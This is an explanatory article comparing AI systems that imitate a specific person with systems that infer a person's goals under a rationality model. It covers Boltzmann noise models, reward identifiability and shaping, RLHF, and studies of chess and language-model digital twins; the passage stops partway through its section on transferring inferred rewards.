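# Imitating a specific person versus inferring a person's goals under a rationality model

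## Copying a person and inferring a person's goals

An AI system can learn from a person's behavior in two ways. An imitator acts in each situation as the person would have acted. A goal inferrer uses the behavior to work out what the person wants, then takes whatever actions best achieve it. The difference matters for safety because people make mistakes, and a good imitator repeats them. A goal inferrer can avoid those mistakes and may end up far more effective than the person, but only if its designers have correctly judged which parts of the behavior were mistakes.

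Both approaches help when a task is much easier to demonstrate than to specify in a formula. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A competent driver balances following distance, speed, lane position and distance from pedestrians, but could hardly write down how much weight each deserves.

### Policies, rewards and noise models

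*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lays out the usual mathematical setting, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state after an agent acts. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function represents what an agent wants by assigning a number to each state or action. Because an action can affect rewards much later, the theory also uses an action's long-run value, Q(s,a). This is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less.

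Behavioral cloning is the simplest form of imitation. Engineers record situations and what the person did in them, then train a model by supervised learning to predict the action from the situation, without using a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same records and looks for a reward function that would explain them. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), illustrates the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. Cloning teaches the robot to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. With IRL, it might learn that the expert prefers roads with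 high speed limits and few stop signs, a preference it can apply on any street.

Real people do not behave optimally, so an IRL method needs an assumed link between a person's reward function and their behavior, errors included. That link is the noise model; the literature also calls it a behavioral model, a rationality model or a planner. A very common choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

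The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value, so better actions are more likely but no action is ruled out. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains that the person chooses at random when β = 0 and always chooses the best action as β goes to infinity. When choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time if β = 1, 88% if β = 2 and over 99% if β = 5. The probabilities depend only on differences in value, and the person makes large mistakes less often than small ones.

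*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews the case for this formula. One argument is that it is the distribution that fits certain facts about the observed behavior while assuming as little else as possible. Another is that it models a chooser who has to spend energy finding out which option is best. The paper also argues that inferring people's values accurately will require richer models of human reasoning than this one.

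Models that share the exponential form can still differ in the behavior they predict and the preferences they imply. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) gave an example with three equally good routes between two places. Route 3 leaves by one road, while routes 1 and 2 share another road before they part. If the exponential rule applies to each turn separately, a driver takes route 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If it applies to whole routes, as in their model, the driver takes each route a third of the time. Suppose a driver is in fact observed taking each route a third of the time. Inference under the whole-route model then yields no preference, while the turn-by-turn model, with β = 1, yields a preference for the shared road worth ln 2, about 0.69.

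### A person who picks A four times in five

The contrast between the two systems is easiest to see in a single repeated choice. Every morning a person chooses between tea (A) and coffee (B), and over a long period they pick tea 80% of the time. Suppose the choice affects nothing else, so each action's value is just its reward, rA or rB.

An imitator trained on this record is given individual mornings (A, A, B, A and so on), not the figure of 80%. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use this point to distinguish imitation from distillation, in which one model learns from another model's full probability distribution. The imitator learns the 80% through its training objective. In supervised learning, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gives A probability p,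 the average loss is −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.8. The imitator therefore reproduces the 80/20 split if it samples its actions from its predicted probabilities. If an engineer sets it to always take the most likely action, it picks A every morning and is no longer a faithful copy.

The goal inferrer puts the same record through the noise model. Under Boltzmann rationality the odds of A over B are exp(β(rA − rB)), and the observed odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. So

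β(rA − rB) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The reward for A exceeds the reward for B by 1.39 if β = 1 and by 0.69 if β = 2, because a more reliable chooser who still picks B one time in five must be closer to indifferent. For any positive β, the reward for A is higher, so a system that maximizes reward picks A every time.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the person sometimes made coffee. If they always wanted tea but were half asleep and reached for the wrong jar one morning in five, the goal inferrer has done better than they did at getting what they wanted. But if they like a change now and then, they wanted the coffee on those mornings just as much as the tea on the others, and the goal inferrer has overridden them.

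Both accounts can fit the record perfectly. For example, when β = 1, rB = 0 and rA = 1.39, a person whose coffees are slips averages 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11 per morning. The goal inferrer always chooses tea and gets the full 1.39, a gain of 0.28. If the person instead values variety, it can be measured by entropy, which is zero for someone who always does the same thing and highest for an even split. Their total for choosing tea with probability p is then 1.39p plus the entropy of the mix. That total peaks at 1.61 when p = 0.8, while tea every morning brings 1.39, so the goal inferrer leaves the person 0.22 a day worse off.

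The entropy term belongs to one of the three noise models that Skalse and Abate count as standard; the other two are Boltzmann rationality and perfect optimality. They justify it as a rough picture of limited reasoning, since a person who expects to make mistakes will avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. If that is why the term is there, the person doesn't want entropy for its own sake, and a goal inferrer should leave it out of the inferred goals. The inferrer should include it if the person does value entropy for its own sake. The person's actions have the same frequencies in both cases, so the answer depends on the noise model, which the designer chooses.

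A fuller description of the situation can sometimes help. If the coffee always comes after four days of tea, a model that takes the previous days into account will pick up the pattern and no longer treat the 20% as error, but someone has to think of including those days.

The value of β did not affect the goal inferrer's choice here, but it could when the inferred gap between tea and coffee has to be weighed against something else. Suppose providing tea has a disadvantage of 1 on the same scale. If the goal inferrer assumes β = 1, the gap is 1.39 and it still serves tea. If it assumes β = 2, the gap is only 0.69, so it serves coffee every day, even though the person chose tea four times in five.

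### Inferring a reward in order to imitate

A system can infer a person's reward function without overriding anyone. In much of the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) literature, the inferred reward is only a step toward imitation and need not match the person's true reward.

Abbeel and Ng assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just collided with something or is in the middle lane. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which measure how much of each feature it produces over time. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the person's, its total reward is also within ε of the person's for any weights of bounded size, so the algorithm doesn't have to identify the true weights. It chooses weights under which the person beats every policy found so far, computes the best policy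 for those weights, and repeats until no weights give the person an advantage of more than ε over all of these policies. A random mixture of the policies then matches the person's feature expectations to within ε. The guarantee weakens if the true reward depends on something the features leave out, because performance can then fall short by an amount proportional to what is missing.

In the breakfast example, with one feature for tea and one for coffee, the procedure might start from the policy "always coffee". It then finds weights that favor tea, computes the policy "always tea", and stops, because a mixture of 80% "always tea" and 20% "always coffee" matches the person exactly. This mixture behaves the same way as the imitator, even though the method has inverse reinforcement learning in its title.

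Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's AI control blog, explains that what Abbeel and Ng call a reward function works as a classifier that separates the person's behavior from the learner's. The learner trains until the classifier can no longer tell the two apart. Christiano concludes that their framework will never perform better than the expert and will copy every quirk that the features capture. This is true of the mixture, but Abbeel and Ng also offer the option of having the designer pick a policy from the list by hand. In the breakfast example, "always tea" is on the list, and a designer who chose it would be using personal judgment in place of a noise model.

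Ziebart and colleagues use a different method of imitation. Many mixtures can match the same feature expectations, so they choose the distribution over routes that matches them with the fewest added assumptions. This distribution applies the exponential rule to whole routes. They fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested its predictions on routes left out of the fitting. On average, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. Their performance guarantee also holds regardless of the drivers' actual reward weights.

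The most general result comes from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which analyzes a learner that infers a reward by maximum entropy IRL and then trains on that reward with an entropy bonus still in the objective. If the method may use any reward function, with no penalty for complicated ones, the resulting policy visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the expert does. The inferred rewards are set at whatever level makes these frequencies equal. With finite data, an exact match is neither possible nor desirable, because the learner would have to avoid everything the expert merely happened not to do. Ho and Ermon therefore match the frequencies approximately, without a separate step for inferring a reward. They train the policy against a classifier that learns to distinguish its behavior from the expert's, as in generative adversarial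 networks.

These methods can imitate a person without recovering the true reward because the policy uses the same noise model that was used to infer the reward. In the breakfast example, a designer who assumes β = 2 infers a reward gap of 0.69, and a Boltzmann policy with that β and that gap picks tea 80% of the time. A designer who assumes β = 1 infers a different gap, but a policy built with β = 1 and that gap also picks tea 80% of the time. Errors in the noise model cancel out as long as the method can fit the person's behavior.

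### Inferring a reward in order to do better

The cancellation ends once a system drops the noise and maximizes the reward. Doing so can let it outperform the person, but it also requires the inferred reward to be the true one, or at least to rank the available actions in the same order. Skalse and Abate likewise write that matching the demonstrator's real intentions is not fundamentally important when IRL is used for imitation, but is crucial when the purpose is to learn what someone wants. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures separately how closely the learned policy's behavior resembles the expert's and how far the inferred reward is from the true one. A method can do well on the first measure even when many different rewards, some of them badly wrong, fit the behavior.

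There are still reasons to infer the reward. Gammelli and colleagues note that a policy that suits the expert may not suit a robot with a different body or capabilities. Copying is also sometimes the harder task. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that a learner can match a demonstrator's reward in settings where it cannot clone the demonstrator, if it knows that the reward function belongs to a suitably small class. For example, if a question has many correct answers and the demonstrator picks among them unpredictably, a learner may be unable to predict the pick but still able to give a correct answer. This depends on knowing in advance which rewards are possible, and that is much harder to know for a person's goals in general.

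### Where current language models fit

Developers train today's language models in stages, which differ in how closely they resemble copying a person or inferring a person's goals. Pretraining is behavioral cloning on an enormous scale. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the model learns to predict the token that the writer put there. But it copies a large pool of writers rather than a specific person. If it gives token A an 80% probability and token B 20%, that may reflect one writer who varies between them, or four writers who always choose A and a fifth who always chooses B.

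Preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is goal inference. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model is then trained toward high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The scoring step depends on a noise model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) models it as a Boltzmann choice between two answers, with a β that developers typically hold constant for all people and comparisons. The common default amounts to β = 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). At that value, if people prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices exactly will score the preferred answer 1.39 higher, as in the tea example.

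Horter and colleagues tested what happens when most judgments are mistaken. They built training data from questions that invite well-known reasoning errors, and labeled the mistaken answer as preferred three times out of four. With β = 1 for every label, the mistaken answer's inferred score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. They used another language model to estimate how likely each judgment was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered β for those more likely to be biased so that they counted for less. Models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the adjustment. Since the simulated labels were the same for both, the inferred goal changed because the assumptions about error had changed.

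Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks neither copies a person nor infers a person's goals. A program determines the reward, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests or comparing its answer to a math problem with the known solution. The model can earn the reward with methods that no person has used, and the training doesn't use anyone's behavior as evidence of what the goal should be.

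## What counts as a copy of one particular person

"Acting as the person would have acted" is clear enough for a choice between tea and coffee that the person makes every morning. For more complex behavior, the designers of an imitator have to decide whose behavior to copy, in which situations, as of what date, and how to measure how closely the imitator matches it.

### The person, the situations and the date

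Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a simple version of the target in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). The system has a large collection of questions that one particular person has answered. Given a new question, it should produce the sort of answer that person would give.

The situation is harder to define for a robot, because the person has never been one. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, another post from Christiano's blog, suggests imagining that the person operates the machine by remote control. The person may have information that the machine lacks, so the imitator uses the machine's sensor readings to predict what they would do. For example, if someone takes an umbrella whenever they see rain, the best possible copy on a machine that can't see outside takes one at random, as often as it rains.

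The target can be a group rather than one person. In the post *Just Imitate Humans?*, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer and recording what they type in response to what they see. A system would learn the group's policy, and its designers would freeze that policy once they were satisfied with it, leaving a copy of the group as it was during the recording.

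The date matters because people change, and because they are inconsistent even when they don't. In a study described below, about a thousand Americans retook a survey after two weeks and repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. A system that reproduced all of their first answers would therefore match only about 80% of their second ones.

Taylor and colleagues also consider copying what a trusted person would have done "given some time to think about it". That behavior may never have been recorded, and a system trained on the person's quick answers copies those instead. They add that a careless definition could reward harmful ways of finding out what the person would have done, such as operating on their brain.

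### Behavior, reasoning and learning

Two systems can copy a person's behavior equally well in every recorded situation and still differ in a new one. Suppose a person multiplies two-digit numbers by hand and often forgets to carry. One system memorizes the person's answers, while another works through the same steps and makes the same mistake. Only the second will get new problems wrong the way the person does.

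An imitator may have to copy some of a person's reasoning to get the behavior right. Taylor and colleagues think it plausible that imitating someone at a complex task, such as designing a new jet engine, will require a detailed psychological model of that person, and they warn that this could be much harder than training a system to do the engineering directly. Christiano notes that an ordinary planning algorithm can help predict what plan a person will follow, whether or not the person plans that way.

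A more complete copy would also learn the way the person does. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines a policy as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions based on the whole history of actions and observations so far. Those probabilities can shift as the person practices or changes their mind, so a perfect copy would capture their learning. A policy based only on the current situation cannot do this. A trained system might still fail to keep up with months of a person's learning.

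### Measuring closeness

The simplest measure is how often the copy does what the person does, but it works badly for anyone whose choices vary. Like the tea drinker, a faithful copy makes tea on 80% of mornings, independently of what the person does that day, so it matches them on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of mornings. A system that always makes tea matches them on 80%. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) raises a similar objection to the usual test of human-like chess programs, which counts how often the program picks the player's move.

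KL divergence compares probabilities instead of single actions. For two distributions P and Q, in units called nats, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

KL divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical, and the order matters. KL(person‖copy) penalizes a copy that makes some of the person's behavior too rare. It is infinite for the system that always makes tea, because that system gives coffee zero probability. KL(copy‖person) penalizes a copy for doing things the person seldom does, and for the same system it is only ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. Behavioral cloning minimizes KL(person‖copy), since its average loss equals that divergence plus a constant. KL(copy‖person) is closer to the usual safety worry, because it becomes infinite if the copy ever does something the person never would.

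A third measure is whether a judge can tell the copy from the person, which depends on how much the judge sees and understands. If the judge is equally likely to be watching the person or the system that always makes tea, the best possible guess is right 60% of the time after one morning and 99% after twenty. Taylor and colleagues point out that a judge who understands grammar but not content will only train a system to write grammatical answers.

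Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give a toy example in which the judges are a travel agent's fussy clients. For each restaurant recommendation, the agent specifies four yes-or-no features, varying them because the clients like variety. A client quits once the recommendations so far are over 100 times likelier under some other set of frequencies than under the one the client wants. Suppose a client wants plenty of vegetarian options two-thirds of the time, but an imitator always gives the likelier answer and so specifies them every time. Each recommendation multiplies this ratio by 1.5, so the client quits by the twelfth.

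Their own standard is that any course of events that would be unlikely with the person acting throughout should remain unlikely with the imitator acting instead. This is stricter than matching most actions, because a single mistake can change everything that follows.

### A robot that can copy only the failures

The main argument of Arbital's post against mimicry concerns machines that cannot copy the person exactly. In its example, a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

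The three possible results are a fast stack, a slow stack and a collapse. The person never produces a slow stack and the robot never produces a fast one, so the only choice is how often the robot fails. The table compares three robots.

| | Never fails | Fails 5% of the time | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks stacked | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Same result as the person | 0% | 0.25% | 5% |
| KL(robot‖person) | infinite | infinite | 3.00 nats |
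| How well a judge can separate them (0 = not at all, 0.69 = completely) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The robot that always fails is closest to the person on all three measures. A robot can match the person only when both fail, so failing more often produces more matches. KL(robot‖person) is ln(1/0.05), or 3.00 nats, for the robot that always fails, and infinite for any robot that sometimes stacks slowly, because the person never does. KL(person‖robot) is infinite for all three robots because none of them ever stacks fast. If each had the same tiny chance of doing so, KL(person‖robot) would also be lowest for the robot that always fails, but only by about 0.15 nats compared with the one that fails 5% of the time.

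The last row of the table is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how well an ideal judge can do when it reports a probability for each attempt, as in generative adversarial training. If the judge just has to name the likelier performer, constant failure only ties for best, because the judge is right 97.5% of the time against any robot that fails in at least 5% of attempts.

The designers want slow, successful stacking, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that training a system to imitate a person does not guarantee it will do only what the person would do, and that people shouldn't want such a guarantee.

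One fix is to score only whether the blocks end up stacked. A robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails the other 5% then counts as a perfect copy. But to score this way, the designers must judge that the person's goal is the result and not the speed, which would be wrong if the task were catching a falling glass. Christiano suggests falling back on maximization, either by inferring a reward function or by having a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behavior. He calls this sensible, but would like to avoid some of the problems maximization can bring.

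### Meeting halfway

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the person adapt to the machine. In Christiano's setup, Hugh is the person, Arthur is the system in training, and Eva is a second AI system that acts as the judge. Eva tries to tell Hugh's attempts at a task from Arthur's. Hugh and Arthur each try to pass for the other, but Hugh must always complete the task.

With the blocks, Eva would first learn that a fast stack means Hugh, and Hugh would respond by slowing down to 10 seconds. Because Hugh now also avoids collapses, a collapse identifies Arthur, who can pass only by stacking the blocks slowly. The Arbital post on apprenticeship learning gives a similar example from a video game. The person sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do, and the judge comes to treat stars as the mark of a human. A learner that chases stars may score very few points, even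 if it could otherwise match the person's score. The remedy is for the person to stop collecting stars.

The method works only if Hugh and Arthur can do the task in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur learns neither, although both can move. Hugh also has to understand what Eva bases her judgments on, and may need AI help to do so. Arthur ends up copying what Hugh does for the training, which may be well below what Hugh can normally do.

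Cohen replied to both posts in the comments under *Just Imitate Humans?*. He attributed the block-stacking failure to too little data or a poor approximation to ideal prediction. He argued that a good predictor that minimizes KL divergence will learn to do whatever the person does, as far as it is able. He thought wanting it to complete the task anyway, by means the person doesn't use, was just wishing for a safe general AI. He also thought a compromise between imitating the person and completing the task by other means was at best no better than plain imitation.

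This reply works better for Cohen's proposal than for the robot. His imitator only types, and a computer can type anything a person can, so its errors are prediction errors, which more data and better methods should reduce. More data won't make the robot's arm any faster. Christiano's point still applies to a typing imitator while its predictions are imperfect. Two imitators can have the same KL divergence from a person even if one fails too often and the other succeeds in odd ways, so, as Christiano writes, "the outcome will depend on what our system is actually doing".

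### One person or the average person

A system can score well as a copy of someone by copying people in general. If most people give the same answer to a question, a system that always gives that answer will be right about most of them. A test of individual copying must therefore compare the system with a model of the average person.

The choice of measure also matters. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates the accuracy of single answers from two correlations. The correlation across people on the same question shows whether the system can tell people apart. The correlation across questions for the same person can be high even for a generic model, because some questions get higher ratings from nearly everyone.

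The first detailed results came from chess. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied 400 online players with at least 20,000 games each. They started from Maia, a program trained to predict the moves of typical players at a given skill level, and trained it further on one player's games. With opening moves excluded, the individual models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best-suited version of Maia. With 40,000 games, the individual models scored 58.0% and Maia 52.8%. But for players with only 1,000 games, Maia was the better copy, scoring 52.7% against 49.7% for the individual model.

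The results were similar on games played after the training data ended. But the researchers had chosen players with stable ratings, so we can conclude little from this about copying someone who is still improving.

Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, the researchers could identify the player 98% of the time by checking whose model predicted the moves best. Passing this test is much easier than closely copying a player, because each model only has to fit its own player slightly better than the other 399 models do, and the small differences add up over thousands of moves. The same models failed to predict about four moves in ten.

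Later work needed less data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents Maia4All, which represents each player by a list of numbers inside a shared model. For a new player, it starts from the most similar of a set of prototype players. General models of human play have also improved. According to *Amadeus* (2026), the Maia-3 models match 57.1% of moves, about as many as the individual models of 2020 did, though on different games. *Amadeus* also tests individual models against each other and compares the results with real games between the same people, which the researchers kept out of training.

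Language models make it possible to attempt copies of people across a much wider range of behavior. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,052 US adults and had an AI system interview each of them for about two hours. They then gave a language model one person's interview and survey answers and instructed it to respond as that person. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5.

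On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations gave the person's own answer 72.8% of the time without being given that person's answers to those questions. Always choosing the most common answer scored 59.3%, and simulations based only on demographics scored 60.4%. Participants who answered the questions again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The individual simulations therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5%.

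Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations were no better than the average choice at predicting what each person would do in five economic games, which test generosity, trust and cooperation and were played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When the participants played again, their own choices differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values turn into behavior when money or reputation is at stake.

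Results on new questions have been weaker. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a model built from one individual's real responses that answers new questions as that person would. It reports that twins in an earlier dataset of 2,058 Americans were about 72% accurate, or 88% of the level people reached when answering the same questions again. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) noted that this earlier work had not compared the twins with models based only on demographics. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

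Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's on average, relative to the length of the scale, so even random answers scored 0.629. The twins scored 0.748, models given only demographics scored 0.746, and a model with no personal information scored 0.734. The difference between the first two scores could easily be due to chance. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

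The twins were better than the demographic models at telling people apart. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with people's real answers, against 0.145 for the demographic models. Twins can have a higher correlation without being more accurate. Peng and colleagues give the example of two demographically similar people who rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A demographic model that answers 3 for both is off by one point each time. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are off by the same amount, but they put the two people in the right order.

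Park and colleagues later found the opposite pattern on the General Social Survey, where their simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. They used a newer language model and asked questions closer to what people had already discussed, so we can't tell from the two studies which change explains the result. But the same simulations did not beat the average in the economic games, so a better model alone is probably not enough. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), published in November, used personality questionnaires and found that models' answers often stayed close to what they would predict for people in general. It found clear signs of individual copying only for particular models and traits, most convincingly with GPT-4.

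The copies also tend to leave out people's mistakes. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers often reflected facts that their human counterparts did not know. The twins also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the simulations stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money, regardless of how much information they had about the person. By contrast, the individual chess models, which learned from a record of actual moves, predicted their players' blunders better than Maia did, and blunders alone identified the player 98.9% of the time.

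## What choices reveal when the noise model is right

Suppose the designers of a system that infers goals know exactly how a person's errors arise and can watch the person for as long as they like. They will learn the person's policy perfectly, but more than one reward function will still fit it.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They found that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but it only breaks ties and adds no evidence about the person. For example, someone who barely prefers tea to coffee would be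 modeled as strongly preferring it.

Under a noise model such as Boltzmann rationality, a person who cared about nothing would choose each option equally often. If someone picks tea 80% of the time, we can therefore rule out the zero reward without a tie-breaking rule. Other reward functions are harder to rule out.

### Potential shaping

A person can take one of two buses to work. Riding the direct bus is worth 5 to them. Riding the café bus is worth 2, but it takes them to a café, where they have a coffee worth 4 before going on to work. Rewards one step later are multiplied by a discount factor γ, here 0.9, so the café bus is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 in total, 0.6 more than the direct bus.

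Now suppose the ride on the café bus is worth 20 and the time in the café is worth −16, so this person loves the bus and hates the café. The total is 20 − 0.9 × 16 = 5.6, as before, so they choose between the buses the same way as the person who likes the coffee.

The change from one reward function to the other is an example of potential shaping. It starts by giving each state s any number Φ(s), its potential. The reward for moving from s to the next state s′ then changes as follows:

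R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, the café has a potential of 20, while home and work have potentials of 0. The reward for taking the café bus rises by 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the reward for time in the café falls by 20. Along any route, each state the person passes through adds its potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure. Discounting makes the two amounts cancel, so only the potential of the starting state remains. Skalse and Abate show that the value of every action in state s falls by Φ(s), which leaves the differences in value between actions unchanged.

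Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) as a tool for engineers, who often add extra rewards to guide a system while it learns. They proved that such additions never change which policy is best. Any other change, except multiplying every reward by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best unless the engineer knows more about the environment. Because potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, someone inferring a person's reward from optimal behavior can never tell which potentials, if any, the reward includes.

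### What each noise model leaves open

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly what remains unknown under each of the three standard noise models. If the person is perfectly optimal, and the observer sees every action that is optimal in each state, the observer learns only which actions are best. The reward function can give the states any values, as long as the same actions remain best. The direct bus could be worse than the café bus by 0.6 or by 600. If the person always breaks ties the same way, the observer may not learn all of the best actions.

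Under Boltzmann rationality with a known β, far fewer reward functions fit a person's choices. Those that fit can differ only by potential shaping and by what Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, if an action has two equally likely results, rewards of 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2 all produce the same behavior. A result that never occurs can have any reward, because it doesn't affect the average.

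The third noise model is maximum causal entropy, in which the person maximizes reward plus α times the entropy of their choices. In this model, the person allows for the randomness of their own later choices, whereas in Boltzmann rationality they assume they will choose perfectly from then on. Both models leave the same ambiguity.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured the size of this ambiguity for the maximum-causal-entropy model, with rewards that depend only on the state and action. They proved that an observer can pick any value V(s) for each state and still find exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy π:

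R(s,a) = α ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state.

In the extreme case where every V(s) is set to zero, the reward for each action is α times the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If α = 1, the person in the bus example takes the café bus on 64.6% of mornings, since the odds are exp(0.6). The rewards are then −0.44 for the café bus, −1.04 for the direct bus and 0 for the time in the café. These rewards fit the person's choices perfectly, because the gap between the buses is 0.6, but they only restate what the person does. Cao and colleagues observe that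 many IRL methods tacitly make a similar choice, which amounts to assuming that the person doesn't look ahead.

### Why mistakes are informative

A noisy chooser takes the café bus more often as its advantage grows, so the frequency shows how large the advantage is, whereas a perfect chooser would take it every morning even if the advantage were small. Mistakes also show how the other options rank. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 has tea on 70% of mornings, coffee on 20% and juice on 10%. The utility of tea is then higher than that of coffee by ln 3.5, or about 1.25, and coffee is higher than juice by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the tea runs out, a goal inferrer knows to serve coffee. It could not have learned this from a perfect chooser, who would have had tea every morning.

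Skalse and Abate prove more generally that Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy behavior determines how the person's reward function ranks every possible policy in that environment. Except in a few special cases, such as a single choice between two actions, optimal behavior determines only which policies are best.

The extra information comes from assuming that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, by exactly the amount the formula predicts. Without a trustworthy noise model, we could not infer from the 20% and the 10% that coffee is better than juice.

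Even with a correct formula, the scale of the reward can't be inferred from choices if β is unknown. Only the product of β and the value affects behavior, so a person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly behaves exactly like one who cares half as much and has twice the β. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, doubling both α and every reward leaves behavior unchanged. The best policy is the same at any scale, but the scale matters when designers weigh the reward against a separate cost, as in the tea example, or add up the rewards of several people.

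### Taking the reward somewhere new

All of this ambiguity is harmless if the system acts in the environment where the person was observed, with the same discount factor. Every reward function that fits a noisy chooser then ranks the policies in the same order, so a goal inferrer can use any of these reward functions to find the best policy. For a perfect chooser whose optimal actions are all visible, the reward functions that fit agree on which policies are best but may rank the others differently.

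But designers usually infer a reward to use it elsewhere. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give this as the reason for not simply cloning the person, because designers don't necessarily know where the system will have to act. Cao and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a forecaster who knows only the old rules can't predict the new ones.

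The bus example shows what can go wrong. The table gives the reward for the café bus minus the reward for the direct bus under three reward functions that fit the person's behavior equally well. A system that maximizes reward takes the café bus when this difference is positive.

| | Likes the coffee (2 for the ride, 4 for the café) | Loves the bus (20 for the ride, −16 for the café) | Restates the behavior (−0.44 for the ride, 0 for the café) |
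|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| More patient planning (γ = 0.99) | 0.96 | −0.84 | 0.6 |
| Café bus skips the café half the time | −1.2 | 7.8 | 0.6 |

In the second row, the designer wants the system to give more weight to the future than the person does. Potential shaping cancels out only at the discount factor it was calculated for. At γ = 0.99, the unpleasant time in the café counts for more than it did, and a system that believes the person loves the bus switches to the direct one. Skalse and Abate use a similar three-state example to show that any change in the discount factor, however small, can cause a reversal, because the potential can be as large as necessary.

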